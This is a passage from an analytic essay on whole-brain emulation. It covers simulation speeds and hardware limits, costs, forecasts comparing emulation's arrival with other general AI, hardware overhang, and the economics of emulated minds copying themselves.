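Some large simulations use steps of 1 millisecond, which gives the computer ten times as long for each one as it would have with steps of 0.1 millisecond. Steps this long can work for integrate-and-fire neurons but not for Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, because a spike lasts only about a millisecond and the program would skip over it. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that even Izhikevich's simple two-variable neuron can behave differently when the step length changes.

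With Izhikevich's simpler neuron model, the arithmetic for each step would take less than a tenth of a microsecond on 20,000 H100s, so memory and communication would limit the speed.

Chips can also exchange spikes less often than every step, because a spike takes time to reach its target. A chip can run ahead of the others by the shortest delay on any connection coming from another chip. If that delay were 1 millisecond, the chips would need to communicate only once every ten steps. At 5 microseconds per exchange, communication would then cap the speed at 200 times real time instead of 20. Programmers could lengthen the shortest delay between chips by keeping neighbouring neurons on the same chip, since spikes usually take longer to reach distant targets.

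Feng and colleagues' program first sends the spikes that have to leave in the current step, then uses any spare network capacity to send others early. In their model of the human brain, messages had an average of 76 steps to arrive, but the shortest delay was a single step, so some messages always had to be sent immediately.

Together, these changes might let a simplified brain run at tens or hundreds of times real time, given enough chips and much better use of memory. A millionfold speedup would be much harder because signals would have so little time to travel. A 10-millisecond delay in the brain would shrink to 10 nanoseconds, in which a signal in a computer travels 2 metres. A 1-millisecond delay would shrink to 1 nanosecond, in which the signal travels 20 centimetres. The machine would have to be about as compact as a brain, with almost no time for routing messages, whereas 20,000 H100s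 fill a large hall.

Power would be a problem too. The Graphcore chips used about 13 nanojoules to deliver one spike to one synapse, close to the lowest figure reported for this test. At that rate, 170 trillion synapses receiving one spike a second would use 2.2 megawatts in real time. A million times faster, they would use 2.2 terawatts, more than half of the world's average electricity generation. The brain uses about 20 watts, so a machine that matched its efficiency would need 20 megawatts at this speed. A data centre can supply that much, but nobody knows how to remove that much heat from a space 2 metres across. Physics may therefore allow a million-fold speed-up in a machine with a separate, very efficient circuit for every neuron and synapse, but engineers could not build such a machine from existing chips.

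### How fast large simulations have run

Measured speeds are far below even the modest limits above. Izhikevich's 2005 run took 50 days to simulate one second of brain activity, a speed factor of about 0.0000002. He extrapolated that nobody would be able to simulate the brain in real time before 2016.

*Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes the Fudan University simulation and lists the speeds of earlier large runs. The table converts some of these to speed factors.

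| Simulation | Size | How simplified | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich's 2005 run, 27 processors | 100 billion neurons, 10^15 synapses | Program regenerated the connections from a rule | 0.0000002 |
| Human-scale cerebellum, K computer, 82,944 nodes | 68 billion neurons, 5.4 trillion synapses | Integrate-and-fire neurons, connections drawn at random from distributions | about 0.002 |
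| IBM's Compass, Blue Gene/Q supercomputer | 65 billion neurons, 16 trillion synapses | Neurons of IBM's TrueNorth chip, wiring loosely based on a macaque's | 0.0026 |
| Cortical network, K computer, 63,504 nodes | 6 billion neurons, 24.5 trillion synapses | Connections based only on the distance between neurons | 0.003 |
| Digital Twin Brain, 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion neurons, 47.8 trillion synapses | Integrate-and-fire neurons, 1 ms steps, wiring estimated from MRI | 0.008 to 0.015 |
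| Cat-scale cerebellum, Shoubu supercomputer, 1,280 processors | 1 billion neurons | 1 ms steps, cerebellum only | 1.3 |

The speed of the human-scale cerebellum simulation is uncertain. Lu and colleagues list it as 416 times slower than real time, while Zanichelli and colleagues give 578. None of these models comes close to the detail of the five-compartment brain. The 2006 Blue Gene run came closer, but it simulated a far smaller network and had a speed factor of 0.00017.

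The cat-scale cerebellum simulation ran a billion neurons in real time, but the cerebellum is a favourable case because its wiring repeats a regular pattern. Programmers can therefore divide it into tiles that mostly exchange spikes with neighbouring tiles.

The rest of the brain is harder to simulate quickly, partly because of its wiring. The Fudan team tested the effect of wiring with an artificial network in which each small block of tissue connected to only two neighbouring blocks. It ran much faster than a network with brain-like wiring and the same numbers of neurons, synapses and GPUs. Assigning closely connected neurons to the same GPU recovered only some of the lost speed. The full simulation also took almost twice as long when the average firing rate rose from 7 to 30 spikes per second.

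Lu and colleagues found that each stage of the calculation ran at under 2 percent of a GPU's theoretical peak. They concluded that memory and communication limited the simulation more than arithmetic did.

In the largest recent run, in 2026, Feng and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 LineShine nodes, using wiring estimated from MRI scans. The program sustained 24 quadrillion operations per second (2.4 × 10^16), only about 1 percent of the nodes' peak speed. At that rate, an emulation with five compartments per neuron and event-driven synapses would run at about 8 percent of real-time speed.

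Small messages are part of the reason. Each process in the LineShine run had to send spikes to about 19,000 others on average, and a typical message was only 357 bytes. Network links work best with packets of several thousand bytes, so sending such small messages one by one would use about 4 percent of a link's capacity. The program bundles messages going the same way to reduce this waste.

These results suggest that the calculated limit of 5 times real time would be hard to reach. An emulation would have to run 325 times faster than the Fudan simulation, with about 1.4 times as many chips. Each chip would have three times the memory bandwidth, but the chips would also have to handle more synapses and much more complicated neurons.

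### Chips built for brain models

Ordinary computers have to wait for memory because their processors and memory are separate, and data has to travel between them. Engineers have tried to avoid this delay by building chips that keep a small, fast memory beside each processor, or that imitate neurons directly in their circuits.

Many teams have tested their hardware on the same model of one square millimetre of cortex that Schöfmann and colleagues used. It has about 300 million synapses, simple integrate-and-fire neurons and random connections within and between its layers. *Constructive community race* (2025) describes the resulting competition and cites work on a communication design meant to reach 100 times real time. The best published speeds for several kinds of hardware are:

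| Hardware | Year | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, 12 boards of small processors | 2019 | 1 |
| Ordinary server processors, 2 nodes | 2022 | 1.9 |
| One gaming graphics card | 2023 | 3.7 |
| neuroAIx, 35 boards of reconfigurable chips | 2023 | 20 |
| Graphcore, 4 chips | 2026 | 22.7 |

The two fastest systems do well because they handle communication directly. neuroAIx has a dedicated circuit for routing spikes, but changing the neuron model often means redesigning the chips' internal wiring. The Graphcore chips are easier to reprogram. Each processor core has its own memory, and Schöfmann and colleagues divided the cores into groups so that each group received only the spikes it might need.

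This speed is hard to match in a whole-brain emulation because fast memory takes up a lot of space on a chip. The model needed at least four Graphcore chips to hold it. At the same number of synapses per chip, a human brain would need more than 2 million chips. Even the small model slowed down when spread over eight.

Neuromorphic chips, which borrow their design from the brain, save time and energy by working mainly when spikes arrive, but the model has to suit the chip. Intel's Loihi and IBM's TrueNorth restrict the precision of synaptic strengths, the delays and the behaviour of neurons. SpiNNaker's designers planned for time steps of 1 millisecond. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the machine at first ran the cortex model 20 times slower than real time, and it reached real time only after programmers redistributed the work to suit that model. An emulation would need to copy whatever a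 real neuron does, so these restrictions could matter a great deal.

An analogue chip represents each neuron with a tiny circuit whose voltage follows much the same equation as the neuron's, so it doesn't have to calculate the voltage in steps as a digital chip does. Because its components are small, the circuit charges and discharges far faster than a cell membrane. BrainScaleS-2, a chip developed at Heidelberg University, typically runs about a thousand times faster than biological neurons. All its neurons work at once, as they do in a brain, so in this case the speed of the individual parts does indicate the speed of the whole.

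The BrainScaleS-2 chip runs faster than real time, but only for small networks. One chip has 131,072 synapses, with 256 for each neuron circuit. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that a cortex model with 3,880 synapses per neuron would need more than 2,000 chips. A human brain with 170 trillion synapses would need about 1.3 billion chips.

Connecting that many analogue chips would also bring back the problem of network delay and make it worse. At a thousand times biological speed, a delay of 1 millisecond between two neurons leaves 1 microsecond for the message, about as long as one hop takes on LineShine. A digital simulation can pause when a message is late, but an analogue circuit keeps running, so the spike would arrive at the wrong moment and the network would behave differently from the original brain. A large analogue emulation would therefore need circuits slow enough for its network,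 which would lose much of their speed advantage.

### Speed as a cost

An operator who could choose an emulation's speed would also have to decide which speed was worth paying for. Running twice as fast takes about twice as much computing per second, but no more memory. If memory costs M per hour and computing costs C per hour at human speed, running the emulation at N times human speed costs M + C × N per hour.

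When computing makes up most of the cost, halving the speed nearly halves the total. At N = M/C, where the two costs are equal, halving the speed saves only a quarter. At a tenth of that speed, halving it saves less than 5 percent, so an operator would have little reason to run the emulation much slower, except to pause it completely.

While finishing *The Age of Em*, Hanson used this reasoning to estimate how slowly the slowest emulations would run. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, gathered estimates of the brain's memory and computing for him. Grace (2015) reports in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that Hanson concluded the slowest would run at between a hundred-trillionth (10^-14) and a millionth (10^-6) of human speed. His middle estimate was a ten-billionth, at which one second of thought would take about 300 years.

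The top of the range is 100 million times the bottom, so the middle figure is little more than a guess. The estimate also assumes that the costs of computing and memory will keep falling at similar rates, as Grace says they had in the past. In the largest supercomputers, though, memory has lagged far behind processing speed. If the cost of computing keeps falling faster than the cost of memory, M/C rises, and so does the slowest speed worth choosing.

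The answer also depends on the kind of memory. For the five-compartment brain, the arithmetic alone would require about 4,600 H100s to run in real time, which would cost $115 million at an illustrative $25,000 each. Storing 5.4 petabytes on hard disks, at $20 per terabyte, would cost about $110,000. At those prices, the H100s and the disks would cost the same at about a thousandth of human speed.

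But hard disks could not deliver the data that quickly. Reading a full 20-terabyte disk takes most of a day. If the program had to read everything on its disks once per millisecond of brain time, the emulation would run at about a hundred-millionth of human speed, however many processors it had. Very slow emulations could therefore be cheap, but only by using storage that is too slow for fast emulations.

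With H100s, the choice of speed looks different because each chip has a fixed amount of fast memory. An operator needs tens of thousands of them just to hold the synapses, even if the emulation runs slowly, so slowing it down saves little except electricity. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour at any speed. An hour of brain time would therefore cost $40,000 in real time, about $13,000 at three times real time and $400,000 at a tenth of real time. On this kind of hardware, an hour of brain time is cheapest when the emulation runs about as fast as its memory and network allow.

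## Whether emulation could arrive before other general AI

Existing chips could probably hold one human emulation, using several hundred million dollars of hardware, but nobody has a brain scan or learning rules to run on them. Premise 4 is true only if the scan and the rules both arrive before someone builds general AI in another way. Testing the premise requires separate forecasts for emulation and for the rest of AI.

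### Sandberg's model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, made the most explicit forecast for emulation. A Monte Carlo model replaces each unknown quantity with a random draw, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to see how widely the results vary. Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios. In each one, his program took these steps:

1. Draw a level of detail, usually close to level 5 (electrophysiology) on the 2008 scale. This determines how much computing power the emulation needs.
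2. Draw a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with small budgets as likely as large ones on a logarithmic scale.
3. Draw a future for computer prices, by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random sample of historical data. Computing power per dollar grows exponentially at first and then levels off. Hardware is ready when the budget buys enough of it to run one emulation in real time.
4. Draw the year when serious work on scanning a human brain begins, at any time in the next 30 years. Then draw how long the work takes, from a bell curve centred on 10 years with a standard deviation of 10.
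5. Draw how long neuroscientists need, from the same starting year, to turn a scan into a working model. This draw has a standard deviation of 30 years.
6. Take the latest of the three dates, for hardware, scanning and neuroscience, as the date of the first emulation.

In 20 percent of the model's scenarios, computers stopped improving too early and emulation never arrived. In the remaining scenarios, emulation arrived before 2040 in 2.4 percent, by 2053 in a quarter, by 2064 in half and by 2080 in three-quarters. The model's overall chance of an emulation by 2064 is therefore about 40 percent.

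Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56 percent of the successful scenarios, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. Sandberg also tried an older set of hardware data and an exponential curve that never levels off.

| | Main version | Older hardware data | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median arrival | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Middle half of dates | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 | 2101–2129 |
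| Hardware last | 56% | 32% | usually |
| Neuroscience last | 35% | 51% | seldom |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% | seldom |
| Hardware never good enough | 20% | 51% | never |

Sandberg thought these alternatives did not change his conclusions drastically, but that seems to understate their effect. With the older data, the most likely obstacle becomes neuroscience instead of hardware, and with the exponential curve, emulation arrives half a century later. He acknowledged that the inputs were "the author's own guesses".

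Some of the hardware scenarios are also impossible. At the top of the model's 90 percent range for 2100, one dollar buys about 3 × 10^52 instructions per second, but Sandberg cites a physical limit of about 10^50 bits per second for a kilogram of matter.

He also left memory out of the model, although memory determines how many of today's chips an emulation needs. If 20,000 H100s are enough, they would cost $500 million at $25,000 each, and about one in ten of the budgets Sandberg drew at random would already cover that. If the 2008 roadmap's 10^22 FLOP/s is right, the hardware would cost nearly $4 trillion. Whether the hardware is already available therefore depends largely on how many compartments a model neuron needs.

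### Why the last piece matters

If hardware is the last required technology to arrive, the first emulation will use nearly all the computing power its builders can afford. In Sandberg's model, $1 million then buys at most one emulation and sometimes only a thousandth of one. Earlier animal emulations would also give society plenty of warning.

If neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, computers will have kept improving in the meantime. The surplus of computing power available by then, called a hardware overhang, would allow many emulations to start almost at once. They might also arrive suddenly, after a long period of little apparent progress. If scanning is the last requirement, the overhang could be just as large, but many emulations might be copies of the few brains scanned so far.

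Sandberg measured the overhang as the number of emulations that $1 million would buy when emulation first became possible. The number was below 1,000 in the most typical scenarios, but several billion in the top quarter and 10^16 in the top tenth. The largest values come from scenarios in which the brain is unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes after decades of rapid progress in computing. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take them.

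The idea of an overhang was originally about AI in general. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined the common argument that human-level AI will follow within about two decades once human-level processing power is cheap. Sandberg summarised their doubts in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). Computing power had grown about a billionfold since 1970 without a comparable gain in machine intelligence, which suggested that researchers lacked ideas more than hardware. Developing ideas is hard to speed up because each experiment depends on the results of earlier ones, so ten thousand people working for one year probably can't do what a thousand could do in ten.

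They concluded that general AI would change the world more gradually if it came early. An early system would run near the limit of what its builders could afford, and they could expand it only as fast as they could get more computers. If the system came late, far more hardware would be available than it needed. Sandberg thought a late arrival dangerous because there would be little time to make the systems safe and the first team to succeed would have a large advantage. He pointed out that emulation would carry the same risk if slow progress in neuroscience delayed it, and suggested working harder on scanning and neuroscience so that emulations would arrive while hardware was still scarce.

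Salamon (2011) added that surplus hardware might run an AI far faster than human speed. This is doubtful for emulations, because communication between chips limits how fast an emulation can run. Extra chips would mostly allow more emulations to run at once.

An overhang today would be fairly small. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, uses a projection that the world's AI chips will be equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of that year. Those chips would be enough to run 2,000 emulations if they did nothing else.

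Hardware could be much cheaper if the breakthrough came in the 2040s. If the memory a given sum buys grew 540-fold in 20 years, as supercomputer memory did between the Earth Simulator and El Capitan, the hardware for one emulation would cost about $1 million in 2046, and $100 billion would buy enough for 100,000 emulations. This is only a rough guide, because the 540-fold figure compares the memory of two machines, not memory prices. Sandberg thought an emulation could compete with a human worker at roughly $1 million.

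Forecasters seem to expect the first emulation to be expensive to run. In June 2026, the median answer to *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated*, a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, was that an hour of the emulation's experience would cost about $5,300. The range was $90 to $236,000, and only 41 people had answered. Few employers would want an emulation at $5,300 an hour, but many would at $90.

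### Data as the likely obstacle

Evidence since 2014 makes it look more likely that knowledge will come last. Max Schons, who led the 2025 survey of the field, notes in the Asimov Press essay that a single 1980s chip could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. That is several times as many as the roundworm has, yet there is still no convincing model of the worm. He concludes that the main difficulty is getting the data to set each neuron's parameters.

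Zanichelli and colleagues agree that models are "severely data-constrained". Researchers have very rarely recorded a brain's activity and then mapped that same brain's wiring. Collecting better data is slow even in mice. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) describes characterising single regions of the mouse brain as a tremendous effort.

Based on figures in Schons's essay, a rough estimate is that recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second will be possible by about 2080, if recording keeps improving at the average pace of the past 40 years. In the 1980s, electrodes could sample about five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 readings a second. Microscopes can now record a million cells about 20 times a second, or 20 million readings a second. Recording the whole brain would require about 17 trillion readings a second, 860,000 times as many, which would take another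 55 years to reach. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recording capacity has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, and at that faster pace the date would be only about five years earlier.

Even that assumes the trend can continue, and light microscopes cannot image deep into a large brain. Emulating a human brain much before 2080 would therefore require a reliable way to infer neurons' behavior from their structure and molecules. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

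If emulation is held up by a shortage of data rather than a missing idea, its arrival would probably be less of a surprise, because datasets grow gradually and a project that scans whole mouse brains would be hard to miss. There could then be a large hardware overhang, but with years of warning. The rules for how synapses change during learning may be an exception, because one discovery about them could suddenly make a lot of existing data usable.

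### Dates for a human emulation

Schons estimates that if researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a larval fish's, a convincing mouse model might then cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s. A human model might follow by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. Costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human model could take 20 to 50 years longer, which would put it between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

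He also expects the first human model to be generic. Modellers would combine data from many people, so the model would not have any one person's memories or personality. It is unclear whether such a model could do a job, because skills depend on what a person has learned, and averaging many brains might preserve nobody's skills. If the model could learn, someone could teach it, but that might take years at close to real-time speed.

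Other definitions are less demanding. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) requires a "minimal brain emulation" to include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate wiring map, distinguish types of cell and work at the timescale of spikes. The emulation itself doesn't have to be accurate or able to learn. Someone could announce a human brain emulation that meets this definition decades before anyone builds one that could do a job such as accounting.

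Earlier projects are a reason to doubt the optimistic dates. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) describes two of them. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, and the European Union's Human Brain Project took up related goals in 2013 with about €1 billion. Both produced useful tools and data, but several of Blue Brain's original goals were harder to reach than expected.

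The field is also very small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades. More money would help, but new laboratories take years to build and staff.

Forecasters on Metaculus are less hopeful than Schons. As of October 2025, 173 people had answered the question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), with a median forecast of November 2073.

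| Forecast | What counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, 2014 | One-to-one model of a human brain, running in real time | Median 2064, if it ever arrives |
| Asimov Press, 2026 | Generic human brain model | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Human brain "successfully emulated in full" | Median 2073, range 2042 to 2207 |

### General AI by other routes

Other kinds of AI have moved much faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model can complete half the time. For GPT-4, released in 2023, this was about 3.5 minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the longest METR's tests can reliably measure. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by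 its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction.

These systems still have weaknesses that matter for general AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results.

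Forecasts for general AI vary widely, partly because people define it differently. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimate that the length of tasks AI can do, as measured by METR, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If that pace continued from 16 hours in spring 2026, then by late 2028 AI could do tasks that take a person a working year. On Metaculus in July 2026, forecasters expected the first general AI system in October 2032.

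The Forecasting Research Institute uses a stricter definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), requiring the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such an AI exists before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it does.

The later forecasts leave some chance that emulation comes first. Together, the institute's two figures imply about a 60 percent chance that general AI has not arrived by 2050. Sandberg's model gives emulation about a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2053, counting the scenarios where it never arrives. If the two were independent, the chance of having no general AI by 2050 and a human emulation by 2053 would be roughly 12 percent.

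That is probably much too high. Slow progress in AI would also slow brain mapping, which relies on AI to trace neurons, so the two are not independent. Sandberg also assumed that serious work on a human scan could have begun at any time from 2014, but it has not begun. In October 2025, the 434 forecasters who had answered Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) gave emulation a 1 percent chance of getting to human-level digital intelligence first, which seems closer to the evidence.

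### If AI progress stalls

*A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) starts from an argument by the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. AI companies have made rapid gains by spending more, designing specialised chips and improving their algorithms, but much of this progress can happen only once. A company can't keep multiplying its spending after a single computing cluster costs $1 trillion. Aschenbrenner therefore expected general AI by about the early 2030s, or possibly much later.

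Koene argues that if general AI doesn't come by then, AI researchers will need new ideas and may have to get them from the brain. He recommends starting on emulation now in case this happens. He wants to emulate whole brains, not just well-studied circuits, because intelligence may depend on how different regions work together.

This is a reasonable case for funding the research, but it gives premise 4 little support because of the spillover objection. For emulation to come first, AI progress would have to stall and the brain research would have to yield few ideas useful to AI until the end.

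A play-money prediction market, *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, puts the chance at 38 percent if no other human-level AI comes first. It has only about seven traders, so it is weak evidence. One commenter there, who has published on emulation, says they have become much more pessimistic about emulation arriving before general AI.

### If governments halt AI

An international agreement to stop AI development could give emulation more time. A halt that began before general AI existed would probably have to last for decades, since even Schons's optimistic date is more than 20 years away. If the halt began just after general AI arrived, and existing systems were still available to help, a year or two might be enough, but emulation would not have been the first general AI.

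The LessWrong memo assumes that a halt has the same chance of collapsing each month. For a halt to have an even chance of lasting 20 years, that monthly chance would have to be below 0.3 percent. If it were one in twelve, the chance of the halt lasting 20 years would be about two in a billion.

The memo uses this model to assess whether spending on emulation now would help during a halt that began after general AI arrived. Suppose an emulation takes T months to build and earlier research saves Δ months. The saving matters only if the halt would have collapsed during those Δ months, which has a probability of about h × Δ × e^(−hT). This probability is highest when h = 1/T. The memo estimates that $100 million spent now would shorten a 12-month build by about 0.3 months, so the chance that the saving matters is at most 0.9 percent. It estimates only a 1 percent chance that both emulations would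 be useful for safety and countries would agree on a halt.

These inputs are guesses, and the 0.3 months is especially uncertain, but the comparison between short and long halts doesn't depend on that figure. Few agreements that could last a year would last twenty years.

A halt would also need rules for emulation research. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that the partial emulations built along the way would give AI researchers dangerous new capabilities. Allowing that work could undermine the purpose of the halt, but banning it would stop emulation too. The memo describes the danger as small and estimates that $100 million spent on emulation would bring general AI forward by only about a day.

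### If AI speeds up neuroscience

According to Schons, the neuron-tracing tool PATHFINDER cuts human proofreading work by a factor of about 80, and many experts expect software to take over nearly all of it soon. But he doubts that AI will speed up the whole project as much, because the project involves dozens of interdependent steps, many of them physical. If a 20-year project included 8 years of unavoidable laboratory work, it would still take 8 years even if AI did everything else instantly.

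Specialised tools like PATHFINDER could therefore bring emulation forward somewhat without being general AI. But an AI that could plan the experiments, interpret the results and work out the brain's learning rules would be doing most of a neuroscientist's job, and would already be close to general AI.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* also estimates how long a human emulation would take if general AI arrived tomorrow. It assumes that AI would do all the analysis and most of the planning, leaving mainly physical work:

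| Step | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Find out how neurons respond and learn | 3 to 12 months |
| Scan and emulate at least one mouse, then check its behaviour | 2 to 4 months |
| Scan a human brain | 2 to 4 months |

The first step is slow because lab-grown neurons take one to three months to mature, and researchers would need at least one batch to work out the rules and another to check them. Testing on a mouse first is important because scanning destroys the brain. If technicians found afterwards that they had failed to label a crucial molecule, they could not scan the same person again.

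The memo gives six months as the very optimistic total and describes more than a year as more realistic, but its shortest times add up to seven months if the steps don't overlap. A three-month human scan would also need about 64,000 specialised microscopes, and the table includes no separate time for building them.

Testing might take longer still. The memo describes long-term behaviour as particularly hard to check. To find out whether an emulated animal's learning stays normal for a year, researchers would have to run the emulation for a year of simulated time, which would take at least a year unless it ran faster than real time.

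A very capable AI might avoid some of these delays by simulating the chemistry of synapses in enough detail to replace many of the experiments on living cells. By the memo's estimate, each simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one with current methods, but better algorithms could reduce that. Faster scanning is less likely, according to the memo. A brain holds petabytes of information spread through more than a litre of tissue, and no known method could read that much from a living brain without damaging it.

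Forecasters expect a much longer delay than the memo predicts. In November 2025, the 76 people who had answered *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (will_aldred, 2024) put the chance at 1 percent. They may think the science is harder, or that nobody will want to pay for emulation. By the memo's figures, an hour of an emulation's work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

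## Whether emulated minds would make copies of themselves

An emulated mind would be data on a computer, and people copy data all the time. Hanson wrote in 1994 that copying minds would have more dramatic consequences than long life or fast thinking, because the number of minds could grow much faster than their combined wealth.

Copying here means increasing the number of running minds. This happens only if the original keeps running alongside the copy, or if two machines start from the same backup. The two minds start out identical and grow apart as their experiences differ. Saving an emulation's state to disk doesn't count as copying, because the backup does nothing until a computer runs it, and neither does moving the mind by sending its state to another machine and switching off the first.

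Emulated minds would multiply on a large scale only if five conditions held:

1. Copying is technically possible.
2. Hardware is free to run the copy.
3. Whoever controls that hardware permits it.
4. Someone wants the copy, either the mind itself or its owner.
5. Minds that multiply outcompete minds that do not.

Conditions 1 to 4 would be enough to produce some copies. Condition 5 matters if most minds don't want to be copied, because it determines whether the few that do would become the majority.

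### Copying the data

If anyone can run an emulation, copying it should be routine, because a program can read the emulation's state from a computer's memory without damaging it, whereas scanning a brain destroys the brain.

Copying an emulation would still take some time, because the file is large. An emulation that can learn would take up roughly 3.5 petabytes, or about half that if its builders could delete the weaker synapses. Sending 3.5 petabytes over a link that carries 100 gigabits per second takes about three days. Inside a data centre, thousands of links can work at once, so if each chip sent its own 80 gigabytes over a separate 100-gigabit link, the transfer would take less than ten seconds.

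Disks to store a backup of an emulated mind would cost about $70,000, while the chips to run it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. People could therefore store far more minds than they could run.

### Finding a machine for the copy

At 20,000 H100s per emulation, the 40 million H100-equivalents projected for the end of 2026 could run 2,000 emulations if they did nothing else. One percent of that hardware could run 20. Running the emulations more slowly would not make room for more, since each would still need the same amount of memory. Several minds could take turns on one machine, but together they would get no more work done than one mind running continuously.

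At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, each emulation would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. If the emulation runs in real time, that is 200 times the wage of a professional who earns $200 an hour. If the emulated person slept for eight hours in every 24, the cost would rise to $60,000 per waking hour.

At these prices nobody would copy an emulation to do ordinary work. The table shows how that would change as hardware became cheaper. The last column shows how many emulations someone could run for the price of the world's 2026 chips.

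| Fall in hardware cost | Cost per hour | Compared with a $200 wage | Emulations for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | 200 times | 2,000 |
| 10-fold | $4,000 | 20 times | 20,000 |
| 200-fold | $200 | equal | 400,000 |
| 1,000-fold | $40 | one-fifth | 2 million |

An emulation would cost $200 an hour to run after about 17 years, and $40 after about 22, if the memory that a given sum buys grew 540-fold every 20 years, as the memory of the largest supercomputers has. Copying an emulation would then be very profitable, though two million of them would still be few compared with the billions of people who work.

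Hanson and the writer Damien Broderick discussed this dependence on hardware in an early mailing-list exchange. Hanson (1998) argued in *Re: overpopulation* that once a population can physically grow fast enough, the outcome no longer depends on exactly how fast. Broderick replied that an upload might need an expensive supercomputer, or might run on a good personal computer of 2025, in which case a tenth of literate people might carry a copy of themselves on their belts. The supercomputer turned out to be the better guess for 2025. Hanson's point may still hold in the long run, but it doesn't establish when the growth would start.

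### Why someone would pay for a copy

Hanson's economic argument starts with an emulated contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about whether more people like her should exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start with nothing. She might well agree if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. The copy could even start in debt, borrowing the price of its hardware and repaying the loan from its wages.

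The same reasoning applies to every further copy. As long as an emulation earns more than it costs to run, someone gains by making another. Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers their wage, until it is close to the cost of running an emulation.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 10,000 lawyers each earn $200 an hour. Clients spend a total of $2 million an hour on legal work whatever lawyers charge, and an emulated lawyer costs $40 an hour to run, including loan interest.

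| Lawyers at work | Hourly wage | Surplus from one emulation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $200 | $160 |
| 20,000 | $100 | $60 |
| 40,000 | $50 | $10 |
| 50,000 | $40 | $0 |

Human lawyers who won't work for less than $100 an hour have left by the third row. By the last row, clients get five times as much legal work for the same money, almost all of which pays for computers. The final number of lawyers depends heavily on demand. If each doubling in their number cut the wage by only a quarter, copying would stop at nearly 500,000 instead of 50,000.

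In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects this to happen across the whole economy, with wages falling close to the full cost of the hardware. Econlib, an economics site, describes this "Malthusian" model as central to the book. Thomas Malthus argued that population grows until incomes fall to the level people need to survive. Econlib says the model has failed for biological humans over the past few centuries but would apply once people could copy minds like software.

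The drop in wages might come late. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson describes a model in which expensive machines at first do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage over people. Human wages rise during this period because the machines make the remaining human work more productive. Wages can fall later, when machines are cheap enough to take over most jobs. Emulations that cost $4,000 an hour would belong to the early period, and those that cost $40 an hour would belong to the later one.

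Hanson also expected that a copy of a lawyer could not quickly become an engineer, because people learn most jobs by working alongside colleagues. The copy could, however, borrow money to retrain if engineers' wages were high enough. He thought a large family of copies might do badly at creative work because its members think alike, but that the similarity might help in contract law, since clients who had dealt with one copy would know what to expect from the others.

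### How fast the numbers could grow

More copies would need more computers, so the population could grow only as fast as factories could supply them. In the comments on Econlib, Hanson told a reader that the emulations in *The Age of Em* would mostly produce what emulations need to exist, such as computers, energy and cooling.

Hanson assumed in the book's calculations that the economy would double every month, or grow about 4,000-fold in a year. His colleague, the economist Bryan Caplan, called this the book's "single craziest claim" in a review on Econlib (2016). Hanson argued that a 3D printer can print half of its own parts in about three days, which suggests that a factory could reproduce itself within weeks or months. He also argued that growth had already accelerated enormously twice, with the arrival of farming and then of industry, and that a third jump of similar size would bring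 the doubling time to between a week and a month.

Caplan replied that hundreds of bottlenecks would get in the way of rapid growth. Zoning rules alone might be enough to prevent it, and natural resources and good sites would be in short supply. If emulations were bad at any essential task, everyone would have to wait for humans to do it. He said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate.

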